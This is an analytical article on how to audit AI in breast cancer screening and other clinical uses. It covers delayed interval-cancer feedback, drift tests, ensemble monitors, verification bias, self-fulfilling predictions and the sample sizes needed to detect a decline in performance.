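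The paired design also prevents a fair comparison of interval cancers. When a radiologist found a tumour on a scan that the AI had cleared, the clinic called the woman back, so her cancer could not become an interval cancer. OncoDaily describes interval cancer outcomes as "not assessable" in this trial. The researchers could still count the cancers that surfaced later among the 19,917 women, which would reveal tumours that the AI and both readers had missed. They do not appear to have published such a count.

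### The PRAIM study

Germany's PRAIM study was much larger than either trial but had a weaker design. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. At least one reader used AI for 260,739 of them. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use it. Some used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group.

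After a statistical correction for this habit, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall was about the same. The correction seems careful, but unlike random assignment, it cannot be relied on to balance unmeasured differences between the groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that the larger and more precise gains in detection come from non-randomised studies, as one would expect if differences between the groups were inflating the results.

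PRAIM's figures on missed cancers are more useful for an audit. The AI tagged 57% of all examinations as normal, and radiologists read those too. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 such examinations, or 0.23 per 1,000.

The difference may be due to chance, another effect of radiologists choosing their cases, or a "normal" tag making readers less careful. Radiologists using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag. If the tag does make readers less careful, reviewers who can see the AI's result will undercount its misses.

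The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, and recall would have been 15% lower. But the calculation subtracts only the cancers that radiologists found in those examinations, so it leaves out any tumour that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

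Data on interval cancers would fill that gap. The researchers planned a follow-up after two to three years, and the last women in the study had their mammograms in February 2023. As of December 2026, no interval cancer results from PRAIM appear to have been published.

### When nobody reads the image

No published study seems to have measured interval cancers in a programme where AI-cleared cases go unread. MASAI measured interval cancers, but with radiologists reading. AITIC and PRAIM estimated how leaving AI-cleared cases unread would affect detection, but radiologists read those cases in both studies. The favourable results from Denmark's national programme and from the UK study of Google's system that ICT&Health covered don't show how leaving cases unread affects interval cancers either.

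Programmes have reasons not to rely on AI alone. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certification covers autonomous use of Transpara. AITIC's researchers, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, say that continuous surveillance of the AI's performance after it goes on sale is "necessary" before any programme leaves such examinations unread.

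AITIC allows a rough estimate of how leaving cleared cases unread could affect interval cancers. If nobody had read those cases and all 11 missed tumours had surfaced before the next screen, there would have been 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, which happens to equal the 20% margin in MASAI. The AI strategy also found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading had missed, some of which would have become interval cancers. The net effect depends on how quickly the tumours in each group would have grown, which AITIC cannot show because every cancer found by either strategy was treated.

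## How long does the feedback take, and what can be watched meanwhile?

Interval cancers take years to count, but in the meantime analysts can watch proxy signals, which are quicker measures that stand in for the outcome itself. The table below lists the signals that follow a screening mammogram, from fastest to slowest.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
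|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of AI scores | Same day | A sudden change that moves many scores | Whether the scores are right |
| Recall rate | Weeks | A change in how many women are called back | Whether fewer recalls mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers |
| Biopsy results | Weeks to months | How many recalled women have cancer | Cancers in women who were not recalled |
| Interval cancers | Two years in Sweden and Denmark, three in England, plus registry delay | Cancers that surface after an all-clear | Missed cancers that cause no symptoms before the next screen |
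| Deaths from breast cancer | A decade or more | Whether screening saves lives | How much one version of the software contributed |

Figures from Denmark's Capital Region show how hard the quick signals are to interpret. In November 2021, the region introduced AI to sort mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist instead of two could read the low-risk ones. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), Ilse Vejborg, who runs the programme, reports recall rates of 2.5% for the 2018–2020 screening round, 3.09% for the year or so before AI, and 2.46% for the first 13 months with it. The rate fell by a fifth from the year before but hardly changed from the earlier round. Neither comparison shows whether the women who were no longer recalled were healthy.

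Biopsies provided a little feedback in the meantime. The programme counted cancers confirmed within 180 days of the screen and found that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 women. But the share of small cancers rose from 37% to 45% and the share of invasive ones fell from 85% to 80%, so the extra cancers were disproportionately early ones. As in MASAI, interval cancers would help to show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous, but in February 2026, more than four years after the launch, Vejborg still listed them as the next step.

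### A fault that begins on day one

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women a year, invites each woman every two years, and starts using faulty software on day one. Its analysts follow everyone screened in the first year for two years. The last of those women has her mammogram at the end of year one, so the follow-up ends at the end of year three. By then the software has handled 300,000 examinations of about 200,000 women, because those screened in the first year returned in the third and were screened with the same faulty software. A six-month delay at the cancer registry would add another 50,000 examinations. With England's three-year interval and three years of follow-up, the total would be 400,000 even before any registry delay.

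The analysts could instead count interval cancers as doctors diagnose them and compare the running total with the number expected by that date, which requires knowing when interval cancers usually appear. Denmark reports the interval cancer ratio (interval cancers divided by interval plus screen-detected cancers) separately for each year after the screen. In the latest round it was 12.4% for the first year and 20.6% for the second, which implies that about 35% of two-year interval cancers appear in the first year.

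The table below combines that split with the interval cancer rate in MASAI's control group, 1.76 per 1,000 women. The last column assumes that the fault doubles the rate without changing the timing.

| Time since the fault began | Examinations | Interval cancers expected | Interval cancers with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50,000 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 year | 100,000 | 31 | 62 |
| 2 years | 200,000 | 150 | 300 |
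| 3 years | 300,000 | 326 | 652 |

Without a fault, the first-year cohort would produce 176 interval cancers, and the analysts would have the full count after three years. The running total reaches 176 after about two years and two months. A large fault is visible sooner. Analysts who expect 31 interval cancers in the first year and find 62 have good reason to stop the software, 200,000 examinations earlier than if they waited for the full count. A fault that raised the rate by a fifth would produce about 37 in the first year, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

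The number of cancers so far has to be compared with the number expected by the same date. A count of 62 among 100,000 women is 0.62 per 1,000, which is below the usual 1.76 only because most of the women have had just a few months to develop symptoms.

Biopsy results should expose the large fault even earlier. If every extra interval cancer is a tumour that readers would otherwise have found, three months of screening would find about 80 cancers instead of 124. With six months allowed for the biopsies, the programme would detect the fault within nine months. The smaller fault would lower the count by only about nine cancers, too few to notice. A programme therefore most needs interval cancers to detect moderate faults, which also take the longest to show up in them.

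### Results for software that has been replaced

By the time interval cancers have accumulated, the hospital may be using different software. The MASAI trial used Transpara 1.7, according to Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* specifies 1.7.0. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, 13 months before MASAI's interval cancer results appeared. The Danish programme also used 1.7.0 in its early simulations and had moved to 2.1.0-B by February 2026.

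Someone has to check whether a new version is better than the old one. Larsen and colleagues ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. Every woman's outcome was already known, so they didn't have to wait for new cancers. Version 2.1 gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was practically the same, 44.5% against 45.0%.

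That figure stayed stable even though many individual scores changed. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 with the new version and 24 dropped below 10. A list of the interval cancers that version 1.7 overlooked would therefore be partly wrong for version 2.1.

The update matters more if a programme lets the AI clear examinations that score 7 or below, as the AI strategy in the AITIC trial did. Version 1.7 gave such scores to 32 of the screen-detected cancers, and version 2.1 to only 10. The number of interval cancers with such scores rose from 61 to 67, a difference small enough to be chance.

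Rerunning old mammograms is probably the best available answer to the version problem, and a programme could do it before each update goes live. But the Norwegian images came from two centres using one manufacturer's machines, and Larsen and colleagues caution that the differences may not carry over to other equipment. Tests on archived images also cannot detect mistakes in how a hospital installs the software or predict how radiologists will react to the new scores.

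### Drift tests

A drift test checks whether an AI's recent cases still resemble the earlier cases it performed well on. Analysts take a reference sample and a recent sample, reduce each image to a set of numbers, and measure the difference between the samples. They then calculate how likely a difference that large would be if nothing had changed. They can run the same test on the AI's scores. Analysts can run both tests without knowing who has cancer, so the result can be ready as soon as there are enough images.

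The main early study, *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), applied an AI that looks for 14 conditions to 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A test combining images and scores raised an alarm during the first wave, after a delay, but the AI's average accuracy barely changed. Kore and colleagues take this as a reason to run drift tests as well as track accuracy, since the patients had plainly changed. The result is less encouraging for an audit, because the alarm did not correspond to any measurable loss of average accuracy. However, an average over 14 conditions can hide a decline in one of them, and when the researchers artificially altered the mix of patients, the scores for individual conditions changed more than the averages did.

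Sensitivity also varied with the type of change. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. It never detected a rise in the proportion of men with samples of 500 images, but did with samples of 4,000 once the increase reached 40%. A programme screening 100,000 women a year collects 4,000 examinations in about two weeks, so sample size is less of an obstacle there than in a small hospital.

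*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether alarms track harm. The researchers altered the internal data of two chest X-ray models in ways that could not affect the models' answers. A test on the internal data raised an alarm all six times, and a test on the outputs never did. They then distorted the images in 30 ways, such as blur, noise and changes in brightness. The internal test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

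The average shift in the models' probabilities was the best predictor of how much each distortion had damaged the accuracy of those probabilities. Predictions based on the internal signals were no better than guessing the average damage every time. For other measures of accuracy, however, an internal signal was the best predictor, so no single alarm works for every kind of harm. The distortions were artificial, and neither model met the study's minimum standard of accuracy on these images, so the results are more useful for learning how to validate an alarm than for estimating how often a hospital's alarm would be right.

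These tests cannot detect some faults. In the worked example, the software is faulty but the mammograms are normal, so a test on the images finds nothing. A test on the scores works only if the fault changes many of them, and fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer. For example, the share of examinations scoring 7 or below was 68.1% with Transpara version 1.7 and 68.4% with version 2.1, even though the number of screen-detected cancers among them fell by two-thirds. An equally large change for the worse could be just as hard to see in that figure. A test on all ten scores would have detected a difference, since the share scoring 2 rose from 5.0% to 9.1%, but it would not have shown whether the software had become better or worse.

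The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs look the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, simulated this with about 590,000 financial transactions and delays of 30 to 180 days before anyone knew which were fraudulent. A combination of proxy signals caught every change that altered the transactions' features but missed the changes that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, propose simulating such changes in advance to find how large a change a model can withstand. They tried this on survey answers, and images would be much harder to simulate.

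It is therefore reasonable to re-test an AI when a drift alarm goes off, as Kore and colleagues recommend. But an alarm is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen, and the absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that it has not. There is also little experience from real use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing AI in many fields. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, but fewer test them in realistic conditions.

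### Agreement among several models

Another substitute is to compare the AI's output with that of other models. Researchers at Stanford built the Ensembled Monitoring Model to monitor AI that checks brain scans for bleeding. Five models with different designs process the same scan as the main AI, and the monitor reports how many of them produce the same result. A hospital can use the method on a commercial product without access to its inner workings.

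*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) compared an FDA-cleared product's readings of 2,919 scans with those of five models. When all five agreed with the product, it was wrong in 138 of 1,617 cases (9%). When at least one disagreed, it was wrong in 454 of 1,302 (35%). Disagreement is therefore a useful warning sign, and it is available within the same visit. But all five models agreed with the product on nearly a quarter of its 592 errors. Most of these involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood, which led all the models to the same mistake.

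The method also helps less as disease becomes rarer. Fang and colleagues looked separately at scans that the product had called normal. When 30% of patients had a bleed, the alerts could improve accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. When 5% had one, the possible improvement fell to 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. Cancer is far rarer than 5% among mammograms that AI has cleared.

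A false-alarm rate of 1.4% might be acceptable to a screening programme. If an AI cleared 65,000 mammograms a year, radiologists would have roughly 900 extra to read. It is unknown how many missed cancers they would find. The method would also direct expert review rather than replace it.

Fang and colleagues also suggest tracking the level of agreement over weeks or months, since a fall could warn of declining accuracy, but they did not test this use. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, so a change in the mix of patients could also change how well the monitor works.

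### Labels taken from radiologists' reports

Most customers for commercial medical AI cannot independently measure its performance and rely on the vendor, according to Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues (2025) in *RADAR*. But the radiologist's report already gives hospitals a second opinion on most scans. A language model can reduce each report to a simple label, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", and a computer can then compare thousands of these labels with the AI's answers.

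The extraction works well. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o got 98.6% of 61,488 labels right on reports of arm and shoulder X-rays. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024) describes an early use of the method to monitor two commercial products on 23,603 scans for blood clots in the lungs or bleeding in the brain. The language model was small enough for hospitals to run on their own computers. The American College of Radiology now uses commercial language models to extract findings from reports for Assess-AI, its registry for monitoring AI. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, in *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging*, present the registry as a remedy for monitoring gaps that many organisations discover only after they start using AI.

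Even a small labelling error rate makes the AI's own errors hard to find when they are rare. Suppose an AI misses one cancer in 1,000 cases and the language model mislabels 1.4% of the reports. There will be about 15 disagreements, 14 of them labelling mistakes. Someone has to read those reports, and perhaps the images, to find the real miss. Kore and colleagues add that the labels can also drift. Earlier research found more negative language in the notes of obese patients, so an increase in such patients could make the labels less accurate just when the AI needs checking.

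Breast screening needs language models less, because readers often record their verdicts in a form that computers can already use. Norwegian radiologists, for example, score each breast from 1 to 5. Whether a language model extracts the verdict or the radiologist enters it as a score, the AI is still being compared with a human opinion. This is case-level review that radiologists have done during their ordinary work, tallied by a computer.

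When an AI clears a case and nobody reads it, there is no report to extract. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals then lose their usual audits of discrepancies, and suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal.

The Danish programme still has a radiologist read every mammogram. Among 53,438 examinations that the AI rated low risk, radiologists found 14 cancers, and in every case the abnormality was new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The AI had no access to earlier images, so the radiologists' readings also revealed a likely reason for the misses.

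## What if the AI decides which outcomes are ever seen?

If the Danish AI had cleared its low-risk cases alone, clinics would not have called back the 14 women in whom radiologists found cancer. Those cancers would have counted as misses by the AI only if symptoms had appeared before the next screen.

Verification bias arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive check. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a statistical correction for it in 1983. An AI that clears cases without a human reader creates the same problem on a larger scale.

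### Missed cancers that nobody looks for

Suppose 100 women in a screened group have cancer. The AI flags 80 of them, and biopsies confirm the disease. It clears the other 20, and 5 of them develop symptoms in time for the audit. Analysts then know of 85 cancers, of which the AI caught 80, so its sensitivity appears to be 94%. The table compares this with a worse AI that catches only 60.

| True sensitivity | Cancers caught | Cancers missed | Misses that surface | Apparent sensitivity |
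|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 20 | 5 | 80/85, or 94% |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 10 | 60/70, or 86% |

A 20-point fall in sensitivity looks like an 8-point fall. Both rows assume that a quarter of the missed cancers surface. If only 4 of the 40 surfaced in the second row, apparent sensitivity would be 60/64, or 94%, hiding the decline. That could happen if women who trusted the AI's all-clear waited longer before seeing a doctor about a lump.

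The number of misses that surface is a better warning sign than the apparent sensitivity, because it doubles from 5 to 10 when the true number of misses doubles from 20 to 40. If the share of misses that surface stays the same, a programme can notice that its AI is getting worse without knowing how many cancers stay hidden. It still cannot determine how good the AI was to begin with.

Some bias remains even when every patient gets some kind of check, because checking the negative results less rigorously makes a test look better than it is. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the definitive test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. Breast screening relies on a similar mix of definitive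 tests and follow-up.

Researchers have often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognised verification bias. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals. These figures are too old to show how common the bias is in research on AI.

### Bail and loans

Courts and banks have a version of this problem called selective labels. A judge who grants bail learns whether the defendant comes back for trial, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. The hidden errors in bail and lending are false alarms, such as reliable borrowers whom the bank turned away, whereas in screening they are false all-clears.

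Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, avoided this problem by using differences between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers have an algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then count how many of the remaining 80 fail to return for trial. They compare that number with how many of the strict judge's 80 fail to return. Every defendant in the comparison was released, so each has a real outcome. The method requires that the two judges receive similar defendants, which is a reasonable assumption if the court assigns cases more or less at random.

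A screening programme could borrow the idea. If some clinics let the AI clear examinations scoring up to 7 and others only up to 5, radiologists at the more cautious clinics would read those scoring 6 and 7. The cancers they found would indicate what the other clinics were missing, as long as the clinics had similar patients and equipment. But if a national programme uses one AI with one threshold, analysts can't make this comparison because the threshold doesn't vary between clinics.

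### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or shortened the patient's life. The pathologist correctly reports cancer, so the audit counts the case as a success, even though the patient goes through treatment she didn't need.

This can hide a serious decline. Suppose the worse AI in the table, which catches 60 of the 100 dangerous cancers, also finds 30 harmless ones. Its total is then 90, compared with the better AI's 80. Ten of its 40 misses surface, so its apparent sensitivity is 90/100, or 90%. Judged by its detection rate, the AI has improved, even though it now misses twice as many dangerous cancers.

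Harmless cancers do not surface between screens, so the number of missed cancers that do surface still doubles. That is a good reason to track interval cancers per 1,000 women instead of relying on the detection rate or the interval cancer ratio, both of which improve as overdiagnosis increases. But the interval cancer rate does not show how many women had unnecessary treatment. Doctors could find out which cancers were harmless only by leaving them untreated. In a randomised trial, researchers can estimate the number by comparing the total cancers in each group over many years, but they cannot identify which women were affected.

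### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Treatment can hide whether an AI's prediction was right, just as a missing biopsy can. Feng and colleagues, who proposed control charts for hospital AI, consider an alert that a patient's blood pressure will drop dangerously within half an hour. If staff give fluids or drugs and the drop never comes, the patient's record looks the same whether the alert was wrong or the treatment worked. A more effective AI will therefore seem to lose accuracy faster.

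Suppose a sepsis alert goes off for 100 patients, 80 of whom would go into septic shock (a life-threatening drop in blood pressure caused by infection) under ordinary care. Early antibiotics prevent half of those cases. Forty patients go into shock, so the other 60 alerts look false. Later the AI gets worse, and only 60 of every 100 alerts are right. By then doctors trust it less and act on fewer alerts, so they prevent only 20 cases. Forty patients still go into shock, so the alert's apparent accuracy is still 40%.

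Shifts in trust occur in practice. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses TREWS, a sepsis alert that reduced deaths and organ failure in hospital. Clinicians ordered antibiotics sooner when they had the alert, and their earlier experience with it affected how likely they were to respond.

### Monitoring only untreated patients

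Four of that paper's six authors work at the FDA, and the other two work at the University of California, San Francisco. They propose monitoring only the patients who received ordinary care, because no extra treatment altered their outcomes. Most of these patients had low predicted risks, so their overall rate of sepsis would be misleading, and the researchers instead compare patients with the same predicted risk. If the AI gives a group a 30% risk of shock, about 30% of the untreated patients in that group should go into shock, regardless of how many others the doctors treated.

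This works if either of two assumptions holds:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have become ill without treatment. Analysts can also adjust for other recorded facts that influenced the choice. The assumption fails if doctors act on something the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looks.
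- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays the same over time. Suppose they always pick out the sickest patients in the 30% group, so that only 20% of the untreated ones go into shock. If the group's true risk rises to 40%, the untreated rate rises to 30%, and the 10-point increase is still visible.

Nobody can confirm either assumption from the records alone, because the treated patients' outcomes under ordinary care are unknown.

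The researchers tested the approach in simulations, using a CUSUM chart, which tracks a running total and raises an alarm when it reaches a set limit. In the simulation of over-trust, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. Over-trust substantially delayed the alarm when the change in risk was largest among the highest-risk patients, because nearly all the patients whose outcomes would have exposed the fault were receiving treatment. When risk changed equally at both ends of the scale, trust made little difference.

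Another simulation dropped the assumption that bias stays constant. At the moment the AI declined, doctors began to give more weight to information missing from the records, and the chart's power to detect the decline fell by 30%. The researchers consider this worst case unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the AI had got worse. A milder version seems quite likely, though, because doctors who run into several bad predictions will rely more on their own judgement. The later this shift came in the simulation, the shorter the delay in detecting the decline.

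Retraining the AI on new data also delayed the alarm, by a median of 80 patients after a large change. After a small change, the chart raised an alarm less than half the time. These missed alarms are less worrying because retraining had often corrected the AI before the chart could detect a problem.

The researchers then applied the method to past records from 2,434 surgical patients, using an AI that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring began in mid-December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020, and its shape suggested that the change had begun in May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, some patients had been exposed to the virus, and the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The chart could not show which of these was responsible. The simulations also assumed that outcomes are available immediately, but interval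 cancers become known much later.

The choice of measure also matters. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, simulated an AI that predicts which patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can book an early follow-up appointment for high-risk patients. If the appointment keeps a patient out of hospital, the AI's correct warning looks like a false alarm.

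The study compared three measures of accuracy, both when doctors chose who got an appointment and when appointments were assigned at random. It also included a naive chart that ignored the effect of the appointments. Across 12 scenarios, the naive chart was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes one of the slowest. Its fast alarms mean little, because the AI's apparent accuracy dropped as soon as doctors started using it, before anything had gone wrong.

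Among the methods that allowed for the appointments, the most powerful one checked whether the AI was overconfident about any group of patients. Random assignment made little difference to that method. With the other measures, random assignment helped when risk changed among patients who got an appointment, but slowed detection when risk changed among those who didn't, because it left fewer patients without one. For this example, the researchers favoured the overconfidence check without randomisation. This avoids an ethical problem for the hospital but again requires conditional exchangeability.

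### Predictions that make themselves true

A sepsis alert directs treatment to the patients at highest risk. But when a treatment is scarce or has severe side effects, doctors may reserve it for patients with a good prognosis. Predicting a bad outcome for a patient can then help cause that outcome.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example. A cancer centre wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is correct. But fast-growing tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped.

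The table adds invented survival rates, with equal numbers of patients in each group. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
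| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months, yet the model's AUC improves. Auditors who tracked only AUC would record a success. Conversely, if doctors use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them effectively, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, and the AUC falls. A hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

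Another common check is calibration, meaning whether 40% of the patients with a predicted 40% chance of survival do survive. It would reveal a change here, because survival in one group has fallen to 20%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have improved their treatment decisions. A useful model must change some outcomes, which makes its old predictions for those patients wrong. An auditor therefore needs to know whether patients did better, as well as whether the predictions came true. The proof covers a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

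*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a more realistic example, a rule that denies ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may fall further without it. ECMO may meanwhile improve enough to save them, but no data would show this because none of them would receive it.

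The same thing can happen without AI. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) examines coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. These patients die whether or not the prediction was right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that the decision gets in the way of learning from the case even if the patient would have died anyway.

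Expert review has an advantage here, because a neurologist can question a prognosis before anyone acts on it. But the neurologist's own expectations may come from earlier patients whose doctors also withdrew life support, so a second opinion could repeat a mistaken prognosis.

### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

Statistical correction is the cheapest remedy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate Begg and Greenes's method with 500 people who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among those biopsied, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

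The correction assumes that people who had biopsies are typical of everyone with the same scan result. It scales the 50 cancers up to 67 among all 100 abnormal scans, and the 5 cancers up to 50 among all 400 normal ones. The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

That estimate depends heavily on the five cancers found in the 40 biopsies. With two cancers, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, with one 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. The corrected estimates were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people who had all had the test. The method is therefore weakest in screening, where few misses are known.

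In breast screening, its main assumption is also wrong. When women cleared by the AI have a biopsy, it is usually because they have found a lump, so they are much more likely to have cancer than other cleared women. Extrapolating from them to all cleared women would greatly overstate the number of missed cancers.

Giving the definitive test to a random sample of cleared patients would make the assumption true. Testing people with negative results is possible in some kinds of screening. In a Swiss cervical screening study, *The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal*, 502 of 12,508 women with two negative tests had an examination with a biopsy, as did 1,031 of 1,334 women with at least one positive test.

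A sample of 500 would reveal little in breast screening, because at AITIC's rate of about one known miss per 1,800 cleared examinations, it would probably contain none. A biopsy needs a suspicious area to sample, so cleared women would first need something like an MRI scan, which is expensive and produces false alarms. Re-reading a random sample of the images costs far less but does not supply the missing outcomes.

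Randomisation is the most reliable remedy when treatment hides the outcome. A hospital can withhold the AI's predictions from doctors for a random group of patients, then compare the predictions with what happens to those patients under ordinary care. Feng and colleagues call this the best approach statistically but say hospitals need to examine its ethics. Withholding an alert like TREWS, which has already reduced deaths, could mean that some patients die who would otherwise have lived. van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers. This shows whether patients do better with the model, but not whether each prediction was right.

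Randomised tests can also require many patients. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a formula for the number needed to detect whether predictions affect outcomes at all. The formula gives about 1,570 patients in each group to distinguish a 10% rate of septic shock from an 8% rate. That number provides only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference, and an 80% chance would take roughly twice as many patients. When they tried the test on data from a fashion website, where the effect was tiny and clicks were rare, it detected the effect only 52% of the time with samples of 100,000.

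Analysts can avoid randomisation by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests. This leaves them with less data, and the cases they discount may be the ones where the AI had the most effect.

Linking the AI's records to a cancer registry exposes no patient to extra tests or withheld care. It also finds cancers diagnosed at other hospitals, which a clinic's own records would miss. The main drawbacks are delay, administration and the need to share private data. Linkage cannot reveal a cancer that no doctor has diagnosed, and introducing it can make an AI look worse when its performance has not changed. In the first example, if linkage raised the number of known misses from 5 to 8 of the 20, apparent sensitivity would fall from 94% to 91%.

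## How many cases does it take to notice that an AI is missing more?

Even if a registry records every interval cancer promptly, analysts still have to tell a real rise from chance. MASAI's control group had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a clinic that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18, but chance alone will often produce 14 or 22, so a count of 22 is weak evidence that anything is wrong.

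The number of women needed depends on the usual rate, the smallest rise the analysts want to catch, how often they will accept a false alarm, and the statistical power they want, meaning the chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The calculations below use the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power.

### Deriving the sample size

Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) is the square root of the expected count. If analysts expect 100 cancers, the count will typically vary by about 10. This variation grows with the rate, which makes two rates harder to compare. Analysts can avoid this problem by comparing the square roots of the counts, which have a standard deviation of about one half whatever the expected count.

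Let *n* be the number of women, *p* the usual rate, and *r* the factor by which a fault multiplies that rate.

1. Without a fault, the square root of the count centres on √(*np*). An alarm line 1.645 standard deviations higher, at √(*np*) + 0.822, gives a 5% chance of a false alarm.
2. With the fault, the square root centres on √(*rnp*). For 80% power, that centre has to lie 0.842 standard deviations, or 0.421, above the alarm line.
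3. The two centres must therefore be 0.822 + 0.421 = 1.243 apart, so √(*np*) × (√*r* − 1) = 1.243.
4. Solving for *n* gives *n* = 1.243² / (*p* × (√*r* − 1)²).

For a doubling, (√2 − 1)² is about 0.172. Dividing 1.545 by 0.00176 × 0.172 gives about 5,100 women. The table uses the same formula for smaller rises.

| Rise in interval cancers | Expected without the fault | Expected with the fault | Women needed |
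|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 18 | 5,100 |
| 50% | 31 | 46 | 17,400 |
| 20% | 170 | 204 | 96,400 |
| 10% | 649 | 714 | 369,000 |

The approximation works well even for the smallest sample. With 9 cancers expected, an alarm set at 15 would go off by chance about 4% of the time and catch a doubling about 79% of the time, based on exact Poisson probabilities.

A programme that screens 100,000 women a year could therefore detect a 20% rise from a single year's examinations. But by the end of the two-year follow-up, the fault would have affected 300,000 examinations and would lead to about 106 extra interval cancers, some not yet diagnosed.

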